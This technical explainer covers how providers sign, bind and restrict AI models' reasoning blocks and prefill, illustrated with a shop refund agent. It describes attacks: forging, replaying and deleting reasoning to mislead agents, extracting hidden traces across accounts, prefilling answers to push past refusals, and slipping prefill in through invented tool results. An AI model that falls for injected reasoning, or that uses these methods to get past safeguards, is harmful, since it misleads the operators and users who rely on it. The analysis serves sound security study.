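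Editing the existing thought is harder. The sentence about the 50-dollar limit is inside an encrypted string, so the attacker can't find it or compute a valid replacement. Anthropic's API rejects a damaged signature. If the shop has turned summaries on, the attacker can find and change the limit in the summary, but the API then returns the "cannot be modified" error. If the text field is empty, anything they type there has no effect. With Google, random damage to the signature might cause an error or make the agent lose its reasoning, but it wouldn't produce a sentence the attacker chose.

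Deletion is the easiest of the three. On Anthropic's newer models, the attacker can remove all the thinking blocks and leave the tool call in place, and the request will probably succeed. If they remove only some of the blocks from a run in the latest message, the request fails. Google's API returns an error if the signature on the current function call is missing, but the attacker can replace the signature with a placeholder, and the call then goes through without its reasoning.

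The agent then has to compare the price with the limit again, and a capable model will usually get that right. Deleting the reasoning would do more damage if it held something the agent couldn't easily work out again, such as a suspicion that the customer's earlier messages were part of a scam.

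## Tying reasoning to its conversation, account and model

An attacker who can't forge or edit a thought may still be able to replay a genuine one, for instance by copying last week's note about another customer's waived limit into today's conversation about the coffee machine. The tag on the copied block still matches, but it proves only that the provider's model wrote the block, not that the model wrote it in this conversation, which matters for the refund.

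To bind a reasoning block, the provider has to record the block's origin in it and compare that record with where the block is later used. Anthropic now does this in three ways. Its conversation check compares the text before a block with the text that was there when the model wrote it. Its account check compares the account sending a block with the account that created it. Its model rules determine which models can read which other models' blocks.

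### Genuine blocks in other people's conversations

In May 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seemed to tie reasoning to a conversation or an account. Green's altered blocks had all caused errors, but he reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that both companies' APIs accepted unaltered blocks out of order, in other sessions, and even in sessions on other accounts. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from a different model, while Anthropic's was stricter about this.

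Green inferred that each company probably encrypts all its customers' reasoning with one global key, since a separate key for each account would make a block unreadable in any other account. He pointed out that this might matter to organisations that don't let the provider store their data, because their reasoning is encrypted with the same key as everyone else's and the key doesn't change often.

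An API can accept a block without the block affecting the model, because the server could decrypt the reasoning and then ignore it. Green therefore looked for output that could only have come from the replayed block. In his clearest example, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. When he put the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

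Most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect, however. Green also asked models to think about secrets without revealing them, then replayed the reasoning in a more cooperative session to try to extract them. The models mostly still kept the secrets. So in May, the API would probably have accepted the copied waiver, but we can't tell from Green's tests how often the shop's agent would have acted on it.

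Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and by the time Green sent his scripts, it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays either, but said it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green thought this was fine, except that it relied on developers. He still advised both companies to stop reasoning blocks from working in other sessions and accounts, although he couldn't say exactly what harm this would prevent.

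In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had used the portability of these blocks to recover hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Willison quotes their statement that all the providers acknowledged the report and that the same attacks then stopped working.

Any form of binding reduces portability, which had let honest customers move a conversation from one cloud platform to another without losing the model's reasoning. Anthropic's signature errors in January 2026 had interrupted such moves for a few hours.

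### Preserved thinking

Anthropic introduced its conversation check on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic calls the feature "preserved thinking" and the check the "prefix check", because it covers everything before a reasoning block. When a caller returns a block, the API checks that four things are the same as when the model wrote it: the system prompt (the operator's instructions), the list of tools, every earlier message, and the preceding reasoning block.

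Schematically, the nth reasoning block in a conversation might look like this:

Bₙ = Encrypt(K; Rₙ, h(S), h(T), h(M), h(Bₙ₋₁), model, account)

K is Anthropic's secret key and Rₙ is the text of the reasoning. S is the system prompt, T is the list of tools, and M is all the messages before the block, without their reasoning. Bₙ₋₁ is the previous reasoning block. The function h computes a fingerprint, a short value that changes if any character of the input changes. When the block comes back, the server computes fingerprints of what the caller sent and compares them with the ones in the block.

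Anthropic hasn't published the real construction, and the formula only reproduces the behaviour Anthropic describes. The error message usually shows what changed, such as the system prompt or the tools, so Anthropic probably keeps separate fingerprints instead of one for the whole conversation. On accounts where Anthropic doesn't enforce the check, a block that fails it still reaches the model unchanged, so the server must be able to decrypt a block without having the original conversation.

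The fingerprint of the previous block prevents a caller from removing one thought while keeping the thoughts that followed from it. If the caller deletes the second of four blocks, the third fails because it no longer has the right predecessor, and the fourth fails with it. Callers may still remove reasoning from the start of a conversation, presumably because the server doesn't check for a predecessor to the first remaining block.

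Anthropic's developer guide to the check lists many kinds of edits. The most important are:

| Change since the last request | Do later reasoning blocks stay valid? |
|---|---|
| Add messages at the end | Yes |
| Remove every reasoning block before some point | Yes |
| Change a setting outside the prompt, tools and messages, such as the maximum length of the response | Yes |
| Let Anthropic's server summarise or trim old turns | Yes |
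| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | No |
| Change the system prompt | No |
| Remove, rename or edit a tool | No |
| Remove a reasoning block from the middle | No |
| Link to an image that has changed since | No |

Anthropic's server can shorten the history without invalidating the reasoning because the check uses what the caller sent, not the server's edited copy. For images and documents, the check covers the file's contents and ignores its web address. The same picture can therefore move to a new address, but if an address always shows the latest screenshot, the reasoning after it becomes invalid when the screenshot changes.

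The check covers only what comes before a block, so a caller can take a conversation in a new direction from any point. It also compares text, and Anthropic doesn't describe any link between a block and a particular session. If two conversations are identical up to a block, it should be valid in both.

If a block fails, the API by default rejects the whole request with an error that identifies the first failing block. If the operator chooses the `drop_block` setting, the API instead removes the failing block and every reasoning block after it, and the model answers without them. The response lists the removed blocks in the `input_transformations` field, the same name OpenAI uses.

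An error is better for a developer who wants to find bugs during testing, while dropping blocks may suit a live product, where a failed request would leave a customer without an answer. Anthropic's interface for large batches of requests drops blocks by default. The operator doesn't pay for dropped blocks, but the model may have to redo the work they contained. Anthropic warns in its December 2026 help article on preserved thinking that this can significantly increase output tokens, and recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap.

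### A system prompt changed at the third turn

Suppose the shop's agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2. In the first turn, the customer reports the broken coffee machine. The agent thinks briefly (B₁) and asks for the price. In the second turn, the customer says the machine cost 180 dollars. The agent reasons that this is over the 50-dollar limit (B₂) and asks for a photo of the damage.

The shop's manager then raises the limit to 200 dollars for the holidays, and the shop's software rewrites the system prompt. The customer sends the photo. The third request contains the new system prompt, the same tools, all the messages so far, and both reasoning blocks.

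1. The server decrypts B₁ and finds the fingerprint of the old system prompt. It computes the fingerprint of the new one, and the two don't match.
2. By default, the API rejects the request. The error points to `messages.1.content.0`, which is the first item in the agent's first reply, since the API counts from zero. It says that the block "is bound to a different conversation". The shop would get the same error if it sent the same request again.
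3. If the shop has chosen `drop_block`, the API removes B₁ and B₂. The model sees the new system prompt and the visible messages, works out that 180 dollars is now within the limit, and produces a new block, B₃, which contains the fingerprint of the new prompt.
4. In the fourth turn, B₁ and B₂ are still in the shop's records and still don't match. The shop has to keep using `drop_block` or delete the two blocks itself.

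Deleting B₁ and B₂ seems safer. Anthropic says that the API removes every reasoning block after a failing one. If this is literally true and the shop kept them, B₃ would disappear in the fourth turn although nothing is wrong with it. If the shop deletes them, B₃ becomes the first remaining block and stays valid.

Losing B₂ is arguably an improvement, because it contained a conclusion based on the old limit. But the shop would have lost just as much reasoning if its software had only updated the time of day in the system prompt, because a fingerprint can't show whether a change to the text matters. Anthropic advises leaving the original prompt alone and adding new instructions as a later message.

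The third request would succeed with Claude Fable 5.1 and an account created before the cutoff date. The model would receive B₁, B₂ and the new system prompt, and would have to detect on its own that its earlier conclusion was out of date.

The same comparison catches the waiver that the attacker copied from last week. The messages before it were about another customer's order, so their fingerprint doesn't match that of today's conversation. To make the block pass, the attacker would have to copy the other customer's conversation too, and the agent would then be discussing the wrong order.

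### Which models and accounts have the checks

The coverage, according to Anthropic's help article, is as follows. New accounts are those created on or after 31 August 2026.

| Model | Conversation check, new accounts | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
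| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of Anthropic's other pages differ from the help article. In the September version of its developer guide, Anthropic named only Fable 5.1 and said that later models would enforce the check for all users. But three later models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, enforced it only for new accounts. Anthropic first applied it to everyone on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The November version of Anthropic's main guide to thinking also includes Mythos 5.1, which the help article omits.

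It's also unclear how the check works on other companies' clouds. The help article includes accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says the check runs on "some cloud platforms" and a failure may or may not cause an error. Developers on these platforms should test the check before relying on it.

Developers with older accounts can opt into the check. Since 14 September, they can also have the API report blocks that would have failed. Anthropic recommends doing this to find edits in real traffic before turning the check on. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as its chat app or its coding agent Claude Code, don't have to do anything.

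### Reasoning that stays with its account

The conversation check accepts an exact copy of a session. If a developer publishes the complete record, including the system prompt, the tools and the encrypted reasoning, anyone who sends it all back will match every fingerprint. On the four models that have it, the account check prevents this by allowing only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, to use the block.

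If an account sends a reasoning block that was produced under a different account, the API drops the block and continues without an error, even when it is set to return errors instead of dropping blocks. This check began with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and does not apply to blocks from earlier models.

Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation on its own platform, and accounts within one AWS or Google Cloud organisation. The help article mentions no automatic link between platforms, so a company that splits a conversation between Anthropic's API and AWS, for example to stay under a rate limit, may lose the reasoning whenever it switches. The same can happen to an individual who changes accounts during a Claude Code session, and the next response is then slower and uses more tokens.

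### Which model reads whose reasoning

The model rules apply even if the conversation and the account are the same. If the shop starts a conversation on Opus 5.5 and moves it to Fable 5.2 when the customer's problem proves difficult, Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning. If the shop then moves the conversation back to save money, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the API drops that reasoning without returning an error.

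The main rules, from Anthropic's guide to thinking, are:

- Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 read each other's blocks and those of other models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No other model reads theirs.
- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 read each other's blocks and those of earlier models except Mythos Preview. Of the other models, only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read theirs.
- Opus 5.5 reads blocks from Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and earlier models in those three lines, but none from a Fable or Mythos model.
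- Sonnet 5.5 reads blocks from Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and earlier models in the same lines, but not from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.
- Haiku 5.5 reads blocks from Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in the same lines, but not from Sonnet 5.5.

Several of these combinations work only on Anthropic's own API and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Reasoning can generally move to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. Haiku 5.5 can't read Opus 5's reasoning even though it is the newer model, so release date alone doesn't determine the order. The model line doesn't determine it either, since Sonnet 5.5 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 4.8.

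Anthropic advises developers to keep sending all the blocks after switching models and let the API remove the ones that the current model can't read. If the shop does this and later returns to Fable 5.2, the model gets its old reasoning back, which would be impossible if the shop had deleted the unreadable blocks.

### Distillation and replay

Anthropic says in its help article that preserved thinking is meant to prevent distillation. Encryption is supposed to keep Claude's reasoning from rivals, but a user could get Claude to reveal the contents of a reasoning block by editing the conversation before it. Anthropic says distillers do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that a distilled model may gain Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons development.

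Anthropic's developer guide gives a different reason for the check, which is to stop anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, "potentially adversarial" set. Anthropic doesn't explain what it means by adversarial. If the new instructions tell the model to reveal its reasoning, this is the distillation problem again. But the phrase also fits an attacker who wants to change what the model does, for instance by taking reasoning in which the model accepted that someone was an authorised security tester and placing it before a request for help with a break-in.

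Both concerns justify comparing the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages. `drop_block` is acceptable under both, since reasoning that never reaches the model can't leak or mislead it. Other features of the design fit one concern much better than the other.

The clearest case is the decision to start with new accounts. Anthropic says it did this because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them, which makes sense if distillers keep opening accounts to replace the ones they lose. It makes much less sense as protection against tampering. An attacker who has broken into the shop's database works through the shop's own account, which may be years old. If it is, the attacker's misplaced thought would still reach the model on Fable 5.1.

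The model rules also look like a defence against distillation. Anthropic describes them as restrictions on moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. It allows movement in the other direction and presents this as a convenience. If its main worry were that borrowed reasoning might mislead a model, it would have at least as much reason to restrict that movement, because a weaker model is more likely to reach a bad conclusion.

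Anthropic's reason for restricting deletion is less clear. Callers may remove all the reasoning blocks, but they may not remove one from the middle. Preventing distillation doesn't require this rule, because a distiller gains nothing from reasoning they've removed from the request. The rule suggests some concern for keeping the model's train of thought intact, but removing all the blocks would also get rid of a suspicion or a reason to refuse. The rule may just be a side effect of linking the blocks together, which helps against replay by making it harder to assemble a misleading train of thought from genuine pieces.

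Anthropic adds a third reason for the account check, privacy. Reasoning may contain personal information that someone looking through a transcript before sharing it can't see, because the block is encrypted. If strangers can't use the block, a shared or leaked transcript is less likely to expose that information. The check also makes it harder for banned distillers to continue old transcripts on new accounts. Although Anthropic doesn't mention it, the check would also stop an attacker from producing a thought on their own account and inserting it into the shop's conversation. Green had warned about a similar attack, in which a carelessly built chat application lets a malicious user insert reasoning blocks into the conversation data.

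Preventing distillation explains more of the design than preventing tampering does, including who gets the checks first and which way reasoning can move between models. The checks do protect against tampering, but customers with older accounts get that protection only on the newest models unless they ask for it. OpenAI's similar checks on organisations, models and rewritten conversations have the same official purpose.

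Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's measures work against distillation, though it comes from Anthropic itself. On 12 October, the company said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and accused the Chinese company Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai didn't immediately comment.

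These figures don't isolate the effect of binding, because Anthropic had also introduced classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning and had become faster at blocking networks of fake accounts, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. No outside auditor has confirmed the reduction. Anthropic can also only count the extraction it recognises, so if distillers switched to a method it hadn't noticed, the count would fall even though extraction continued. KultureGeek also points out that distillers who gave up on Claude may have moved to another provider.

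## Prefill: beginning the model's turn for it

Anthropic's binding checks apply to reasoning that a model has already written, whereas prefill starts a new turn. The shop could use prefill to begin its agent's reply with an apology, or to begin the agent's reasoning with "check the limit first". Developers call both prefill, but the two affect the model very differently.

### Prefilling the answer and prefilling the reasoning

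A reasoning model's turn usually has a fixed order: a marker that opens the turn, a marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning itself, a marker that closes it, and the answer. The effect of a prefill depends on where in this order it stops. Suppose the shop's agent has to reply to the customer with the broken coffee machine:

| Request | In the turn before the model starts | What the model then writes |
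|---|---|---|
| No prefill | The marker that opens the turn | Its reasoning, then the answer |
| Reasoning prefill | The markers that open the turn and the reasoning, then "Check the limit first." | The rest of the reasoning, then the answer |
| Answer prefill | The marker that opens the turn, in some formats an empty reasoning section, then "I'm happy to refund" | The rest of the answer |

With the answer prefill, the model will probably not reason. The training examples for this format put reasoning before the answer, so once an answer has started, the most likely next token continues it. After "I'm happy to refund", the most likely continuation is an amount, which the agent has to name without having compared 180 dollars with the limit.

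A model given a reasoning prefill still does its own reasoning, but the prefill influences its direction. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write a prefill, and some hosted services accept them too.

The distinction is less clear when a model has no separate reasoning section, or the developer has switched it off. The developer can then ask the model to work through the problem in its visible reply, and can prefill that reply with "First, the refund limit is". This counts as an answer prefill, but the model's reasoning continues from the developer's words.

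### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic used to promote answer prefill. In its old text interface, the caller wrote the whole conversation as one string, ending with the label that opened the assistant's turn. The Messages API replaced the string with a list of messages but still let the caller begin the reply. In an example from Anthropic's guide to the change, the last message is an assistant message reading "Hello, my name is", and the response continues with " Claude".

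Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "unique ability" and claimed that a few prefilled sentences could sometimes "vastly improve" Claude's performance. In its code example, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The caller starts Claude's reply by writing that it doesn't have one but that, if it had to pick, it would choose green "because", which leaves Claude to supply a reason for the caller's choice.

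Most of the recommended uses were more practical. In a 2025 version of the page, Anthropic asked Claude to extract the name, size, price and colours of a smart home device from a product description. Claude added an introduction and a closing remark around the data, but when its reply was prefilled with an opening brace, it returned only the data, which is easier for a program to read. In another example, starting Claude's reply with the name Sherlock Holmes in brackets kept it in character as the detective after 50 turns.

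Anthropic then restricted prefill in two steps:

| Models | Prefill with thinking off | Prefill with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accepted | These models had no thinking mode |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4.5 models | Accepted | Refused |
| Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude 4.6 and later | Refused | Refused |

Anthropic first restricted prefill when it introduced thinking. In its early 2025 guide to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it told developers that they couldn't prefill responses when thinking was enabled. According to Anthropic's main guide to thinking, newer models now return an error for any request that ends with a prefilled assistant turn. The old address of the page that recommended prefill now leads to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*, which doesn't mention the technique.

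Neither version of the rule allowed callers to prefill the model's reasoning. With thinking on, they couldn't begin the model's turn at all, and an invented thinking block would have failed the signature check. The second version only removed the ability to prefill the answer with thinking off, including by starting the model's visible working. Developers who still want to prefill answers have to use an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

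The change broke some tools that developers used but hadn't written. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted an error log in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The error read "This model does not support assistant message prefill". The user estimated that at least 70% of requests were failing, and couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed its API or Google had changed the requests.

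### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic's migration guides give little explanation for the removal of prefill. The guide for Opus 5 describes the removal as "carried over from Opus 4.6" and names some replacements, but doesn't give a reason for the change. The entries on prefill in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* only describe the error and recommend instructions in the system prompt.

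Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it.

This explains why most developers can manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic blocks it, since developers who don't need it could ignore it. The ban has a clear technical reason when thinking is on, because an answer prefill would leave the model no place to think. That reason doesn't apply when thinking is off. Anthropic may simply have preferred one rule for all requests, especially as more of its models always have thinking on.

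Preventing abuse may be another reason for the change, though Anthropic doesn't mention this risk in its explanation. Anthropic lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the common uses of prefill, and the same technique could work on necessary ones. Someone who wants help with a break-in could start the answer with "Certainly. The first step is", and the model would have to abandon that sentence to refuse.

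If abuse was the reason, the rule is mostly aimed at dishonest developers. An attacker who can edit the shop's stored conversations could end one with an unfinished assistant message, but the shop's software would then add the customer's next message or a tool result. The attacker's text would no longer come last in the request, so it wouldn't be a prefill. The model would still read it, because Anthropic allows callers to supply assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

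The ban on prefill also applies only to the last message in the request. Anthropic treats a tool loop as one assistant turn, so a caller could write an opening sentence, an invented tool call and its result, and the model would continue the same turn. The request would end with a tool result, which has the user's role, so the ban wouldn't apply. The model could think about the result before continuing, though, which it can't do after an ordinary answer prefill.

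### The replacements

Anthropic suggests a replacement for each common use of prefill. It doesn't discuss what callers lose by switching, but the main differences are fairly clear:

| Use of prefill | Anthropic's replacement | What the caller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Getting JSON or one of a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, a tool with a list of allowed labels, or a plain request with retries | Little, if structured outputs are available |
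| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with software to remove any introduction that remains | Certainty about the first words |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message | A way to push past a refusal |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue | An exact join, since the model may repeat or reword something |
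| Repeating a reminder in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's message, or context from a tool | The reminder no longer looks like the model's own words |

Most of these replacements ask the model to do what prefill did for it. For a capable model, the difference in results may be small. The shop can tell its agent to begin every reply with an apology, and it will nearly always get one. But a program that fails if the apology is missing now has to check each reply, which it didn't have to do when it wrote the first words itself.

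### Forced tool calls

A caller can also determine how a turn begins by forcing the model to use a tool. In Anthropic's API, the `tool_choice` setting is normally `auto`, which lets the model decide whether to call a tool. With `any`, the model has to call one of the available tools, and with `tool`, it has to call the one the caller names. Where Anthropic accepts a forced call, the response starts with the call and contains no thinking block.

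Forcing a tool call has much the same effect as prefilling an answer. Suppose the shop forces a call to the refund tool as soon as the agent knows the price of the coffee machine. The agent has to enter an amount immediately, and 180 is the most prominent number in the conversation. Forcing a call to the order lookup tool would be less risky, because the agent only has to copy the order number.

Anthropic has restricted forced calls more gradually than prefill. They were incompatible with thinking on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they still are in the older manual thinking mode. Models in adaptive mode generally accept them, but these six refuse them on every request:

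- Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2
- Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1
- Claude Opus 5.5
- Claude Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the error message and the alternatives but no reason. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many providers' models, gives one in its guide to Fable 5.1. The guide says that forcing a tool call on models that always have thinking on makes them skip their thinking and fit their reasoning into the tool's arguments. It adds that thinking first improves those arguments, but gives no measurements.

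The first part of this explanation matches Anthropic's statement that forced calls come without a thinking block. It also fits Haiku 5.5, which still accepts forced calls and lets developers turn thinking off. But it doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic let developers force tool calls on Fable 5, which also has thinking permanently on. Anthropic may have decided only later that the loss of quality was worth preventing.

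Developers now have to leave `tool_choice` on `auto` and name the tool in their instructions. In Anthropic's example for Fable 5.1, which closely resembles the shop, a customer of an electronics store asks whether they can return headphones they have opened. The store wants the assistant to search its help centre before answering, so its software adds a system message after the customer's question. The message says that the application requires a search and that the response must begin with it. Because the message comes at the end, it doesn't invalidate earlier reasoning, provided the store keeps it in the history on later requests.

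The model can think before it makes the call, but it could ignore the instruction. OpenRouter says Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions reliably. If the search is essential, the store can have its software check for the call and try again if it's missing. Developers can still forbid tools with the value `none`, even on models that refuse forced calls.

### What structured outputs can and can't do

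Many developers used prefill or forced tool calls just to get data in a predictable format. Structured outputs do this better because they control the whole output, whereas prefilling an opening brace only made JSON likely. The developer supplies a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value in each, and such systems usually enforce it by blocking, at every step, any token that would break it.

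Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes two versions of the feature for Claude. JSON outputs apply the schema to the model's text response, and strict tool use applies it to the arguments of a tool call. OpenRouter points out that structured outputs constrain the format without skipping the thinking. The shop's agent could therefore reason about the limit and then return an object with an order number and an amount.

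A schema can't guarantee that the amount is right. If the agent misreads the limit, it can return 180 in valid JSON. Strict tool use also doesn't make the model call a tool. It only controls the arguments if the model calls one, so it replaces half of what a forced call did.

A schema also can't begin the model's reasoning. The shop could add a `refund_limit` field before the amount, so that the agent would have to write down a limit before naming a sum. This might catch some mistakes, but the agent fills in the field after it has finished thinking, when it may already have settled on 180 dollars. Structured outputs are also little help with ordinary prose, such as continuing an interrupted letter or keeping Sherlock Holmes in character.

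Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs on Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, though they can on Opus 5.5. Anthropic tells these organisations to rely on instructions alone with Fable 5.1, and to check the output in their own code with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. With thinking off, a request for JSON output can make Haiku 5.5 skip a tool call that it needs.

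### OpenAI and Google

It is unclear whether OpenAI's and Google's hosted APIs let a caller begin the model's turn. Both accept assistant messages in a conversation's history, but a final assistant message is a prefill only if the API leaves it open for the model to continue. If the API instead closed the message and had the model start a new one, the request would succeed and the model would read the caller's words, but it could still reason before replying.

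The evidence for Google is weak. In the forum thread *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user reports that creating a file failed with Claude but worked with Gemini. The user blames a final assistant message, which Claude rejects. This suggests that Gemini accepts such messages, but the software may have built a different request for Gemini, and a successful request wouldn't show that Gemini had continued the message.

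OpenAI's format for its open-weight models puts reasoning and answers in separate messages. If its hosted models use something similar, the API could easily treat the caller's text as a finished message and let the model reason afterwards.

A developer could test either API by ending the last message with an unfinished word, as in "The refund limit is fif". If the reply begins with "ty dollars", the API has probably left the message open; if it begins with a complete sentence, the API has probably closed it. The number of reasoning tokens would then indicate whether the model had reasoned before replying.

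## Open-weight models and APIs with plain-text reasoning

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can write anything into its agent's reasoning. It doesn't have to test whether the last message stays open for the model to continue, because its own software controls that. Some hosted services give callers part of this control by exchanging reasoning with them as plain text. These services still build the token sequence themselves, so a caller can write only where the service accepts text.

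### Why a signature can't stop whoever runs the model

A signature check is code that runs before the server turns the conversation into tokens, which are all the model receives. When Anthropic's API rejects a forged thinking block, the request never reaches Claude. Someone who runs a downloaded model also runs the server, so they can remove the check or never install it.

Building the check into the model wouldn't help. The model would need a secret key to sign its own reasoning, and the key would be on the same machine as the weights. The person running the model could copy it and sign whatever they wanted.

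Suppose the shop runs gpt-oss and wants every trace to begin with a reminder about refunds. In OpenAI's harmony format, the prompt normally ends with a marker that starts a message and the word "assistant", and the model writes everything after that. The shop's software can simply keep writing:

| Piece of the agent's turn, in order | Usual author | Author with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that starts a message, then "assistant" | Shop | Shop |
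| Marker that introduces the channel, then "analysis" | Model | Shop |
| Marker that opens the text | Model | Shop |
| "The refund limit is 50 dollars, so I need the price first." | Nobody | Shop |
| The rest of the reasoning | Model | Model |
| Marker that ends the message | Model | Model |
| The tool call or the answer | Model | Model |

Each marker is an entry in the model's vocabulary. The marker that starts a message is number 200006, and it works the same way whether the model or the shop's software wrote it.

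The shop could also follow its reminder with the marker that ends the message. In many formats this would end the reasoning, but gpt-oss can write several analysis messages in a row. The model might therefore write another one, or it might go straight to a tool call or an answer. It is more likely to keep reasoning if the shop leaves the message open.

When the order lookup returns a price of 180 dollars, the shop can just as easily rewrite the earlier reasoning before the model continues. It can also stop the model mid-sentence, replace the last line and let it go on. The shop's software can label the inserted words in its logs, so they needn't mislead anyone who reads the trace later.

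### OpenAI's two policies

OpenAI treats gpt-oss very differently from its hosted models. In its sample code for harmony, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and a programmer has typed the model's reasoning (that it needs the weather tool) by hand in an analysis message. The programmer also wrote the tool call and its result. OpenAI's sample code for its hosted API includes a hand-typed commentary message, but no hand-typed reasoning.

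OpenAI says the raw gpt-oss trace is meant for tool calls and for analysis and safety research by the people who implement the model. OpenAI added a plain-text type, `reasoning_text`, to its Responses API specification to carry the trace. It had no equivalent specification for Chat Completions because its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being".

OpenAI's reasons for hiding the o1 trace in 2024 included competitive advantage and concern about unaligned text. Hiding gpt-oss traces would do little to protect its competitive advantage, since anyone with the weights can generate as many as they like. The concern about unaligned text still applies, because OpenAI warns that it didn't train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final answer, and it advises against showing that channel to end users. In OpenAI's own products, a separate model summarizes the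 reasoning and blocks harmful content.

With gpt-oss, however, this is only advice. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that once it has released the weights, it can't add protections or revoke anyone's access. It says some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match those in its API.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and sells access to the models through an API. The API returns reasoning as plain text in the field `reasoning_content`. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, if the model answered without calling a tool, the API ignores that reasoning when the caller sends it back on later turns. If the model called a tool, the caller must include the reasoning in every later request, even after the final answer, or the API returns an error.

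The rule used to be the opposite. In early 2025, DeepSeek's API returned an error if a caller included the field, according to a copy of the old documentation in Glama's *Scrapbox Cosense MCP Server*. DeepSeek's reasoning model couldn't call functions then, so it never had to resume its reasoning partway through a turn.

DeepSeek's current example shows how old reasoning can affect a new turn. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model looks up the date, works out in its reasoning that tomorrow is 20 April 2026, and requests the forecast. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model requests the forecast without looking up the date again. If someone had changed the date in the stored reasoning, the model might have asked for the wrong day. It might also have noticed the mismatch, because the lookup's result would still contain the right date.

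DeepSeek doesn't mention a signature or any other check that the returned text is genuine. ClawHub's bug report *DeepSeek V4 Reasoning Bug* claims that the API accepts an empty string as long as the field is present. This is a weak source, but the claim fits the quoted error message, where the only stated requirement is that the reasoning "must be passed back". If the API checks only for the field, an attacker in the shop's database could rewrite the agent's earlier reasoning to say that the limit was waived, an edit that Anthropic's signatures prevent.

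DeepSeek also offers prefill as a beta feature. As DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains, the caller sends the request to a separate address, ends the message list with an assistant message and sets that message's `prefix` parameter to true. In DeepSeek's example, the caller starts the reply with the characters that open a Python code block, so the model writes code instead of an introduction. A stop setting ends the reply when the code block closes.

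That example prefills only the answer, but the caller can also prefill the reasoning. According to DeepSeek's reference page *Chat Completions API*, the caller can fill in `reasoning_content` on the last assistant message in thinking mode if `prefix` is true. The shop could put "Check the limit first" there. OpenAI and Anthropic document nothing like this for their hosted models.

DeepSeek describes the field as input for the message's chain of thought, but doesn't say whether the model continues that chain of thought or treats it as finished and starts the answer. If the model treats it as finished, the shop would have to supply all the reasoning, because an agent given only "Check the limit first" would answer without having checked anything. The shop could find out by sending that sentence with no answer text and seeing whether the response contains more reasoning.

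DeepSeek is stricter about forced tool calls, which it refuses in thinking mode. It doesn't say why, but the likely reason, as with Claude, is that a forced call makes the model skip its thinking. DeepSeek is probably not trying to prevent tampering, since it lets callers write the model's reasoning.

### Kimi, GLM and MiMo

Moonshot AI, also based in China, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model. For K3 and the newer K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tells callers to return each assistant message complete and unchanged, including the reasoning, whether or not the model used a tool. Moonshot calls this "Preserved Thinking", the same name Anthropic uses for its conversation check, but Moonshot's feature only keeps earlier reasoning in the context, where the caller pays for it as input. Moonshot doesn't describe any check that the text is unchanged.

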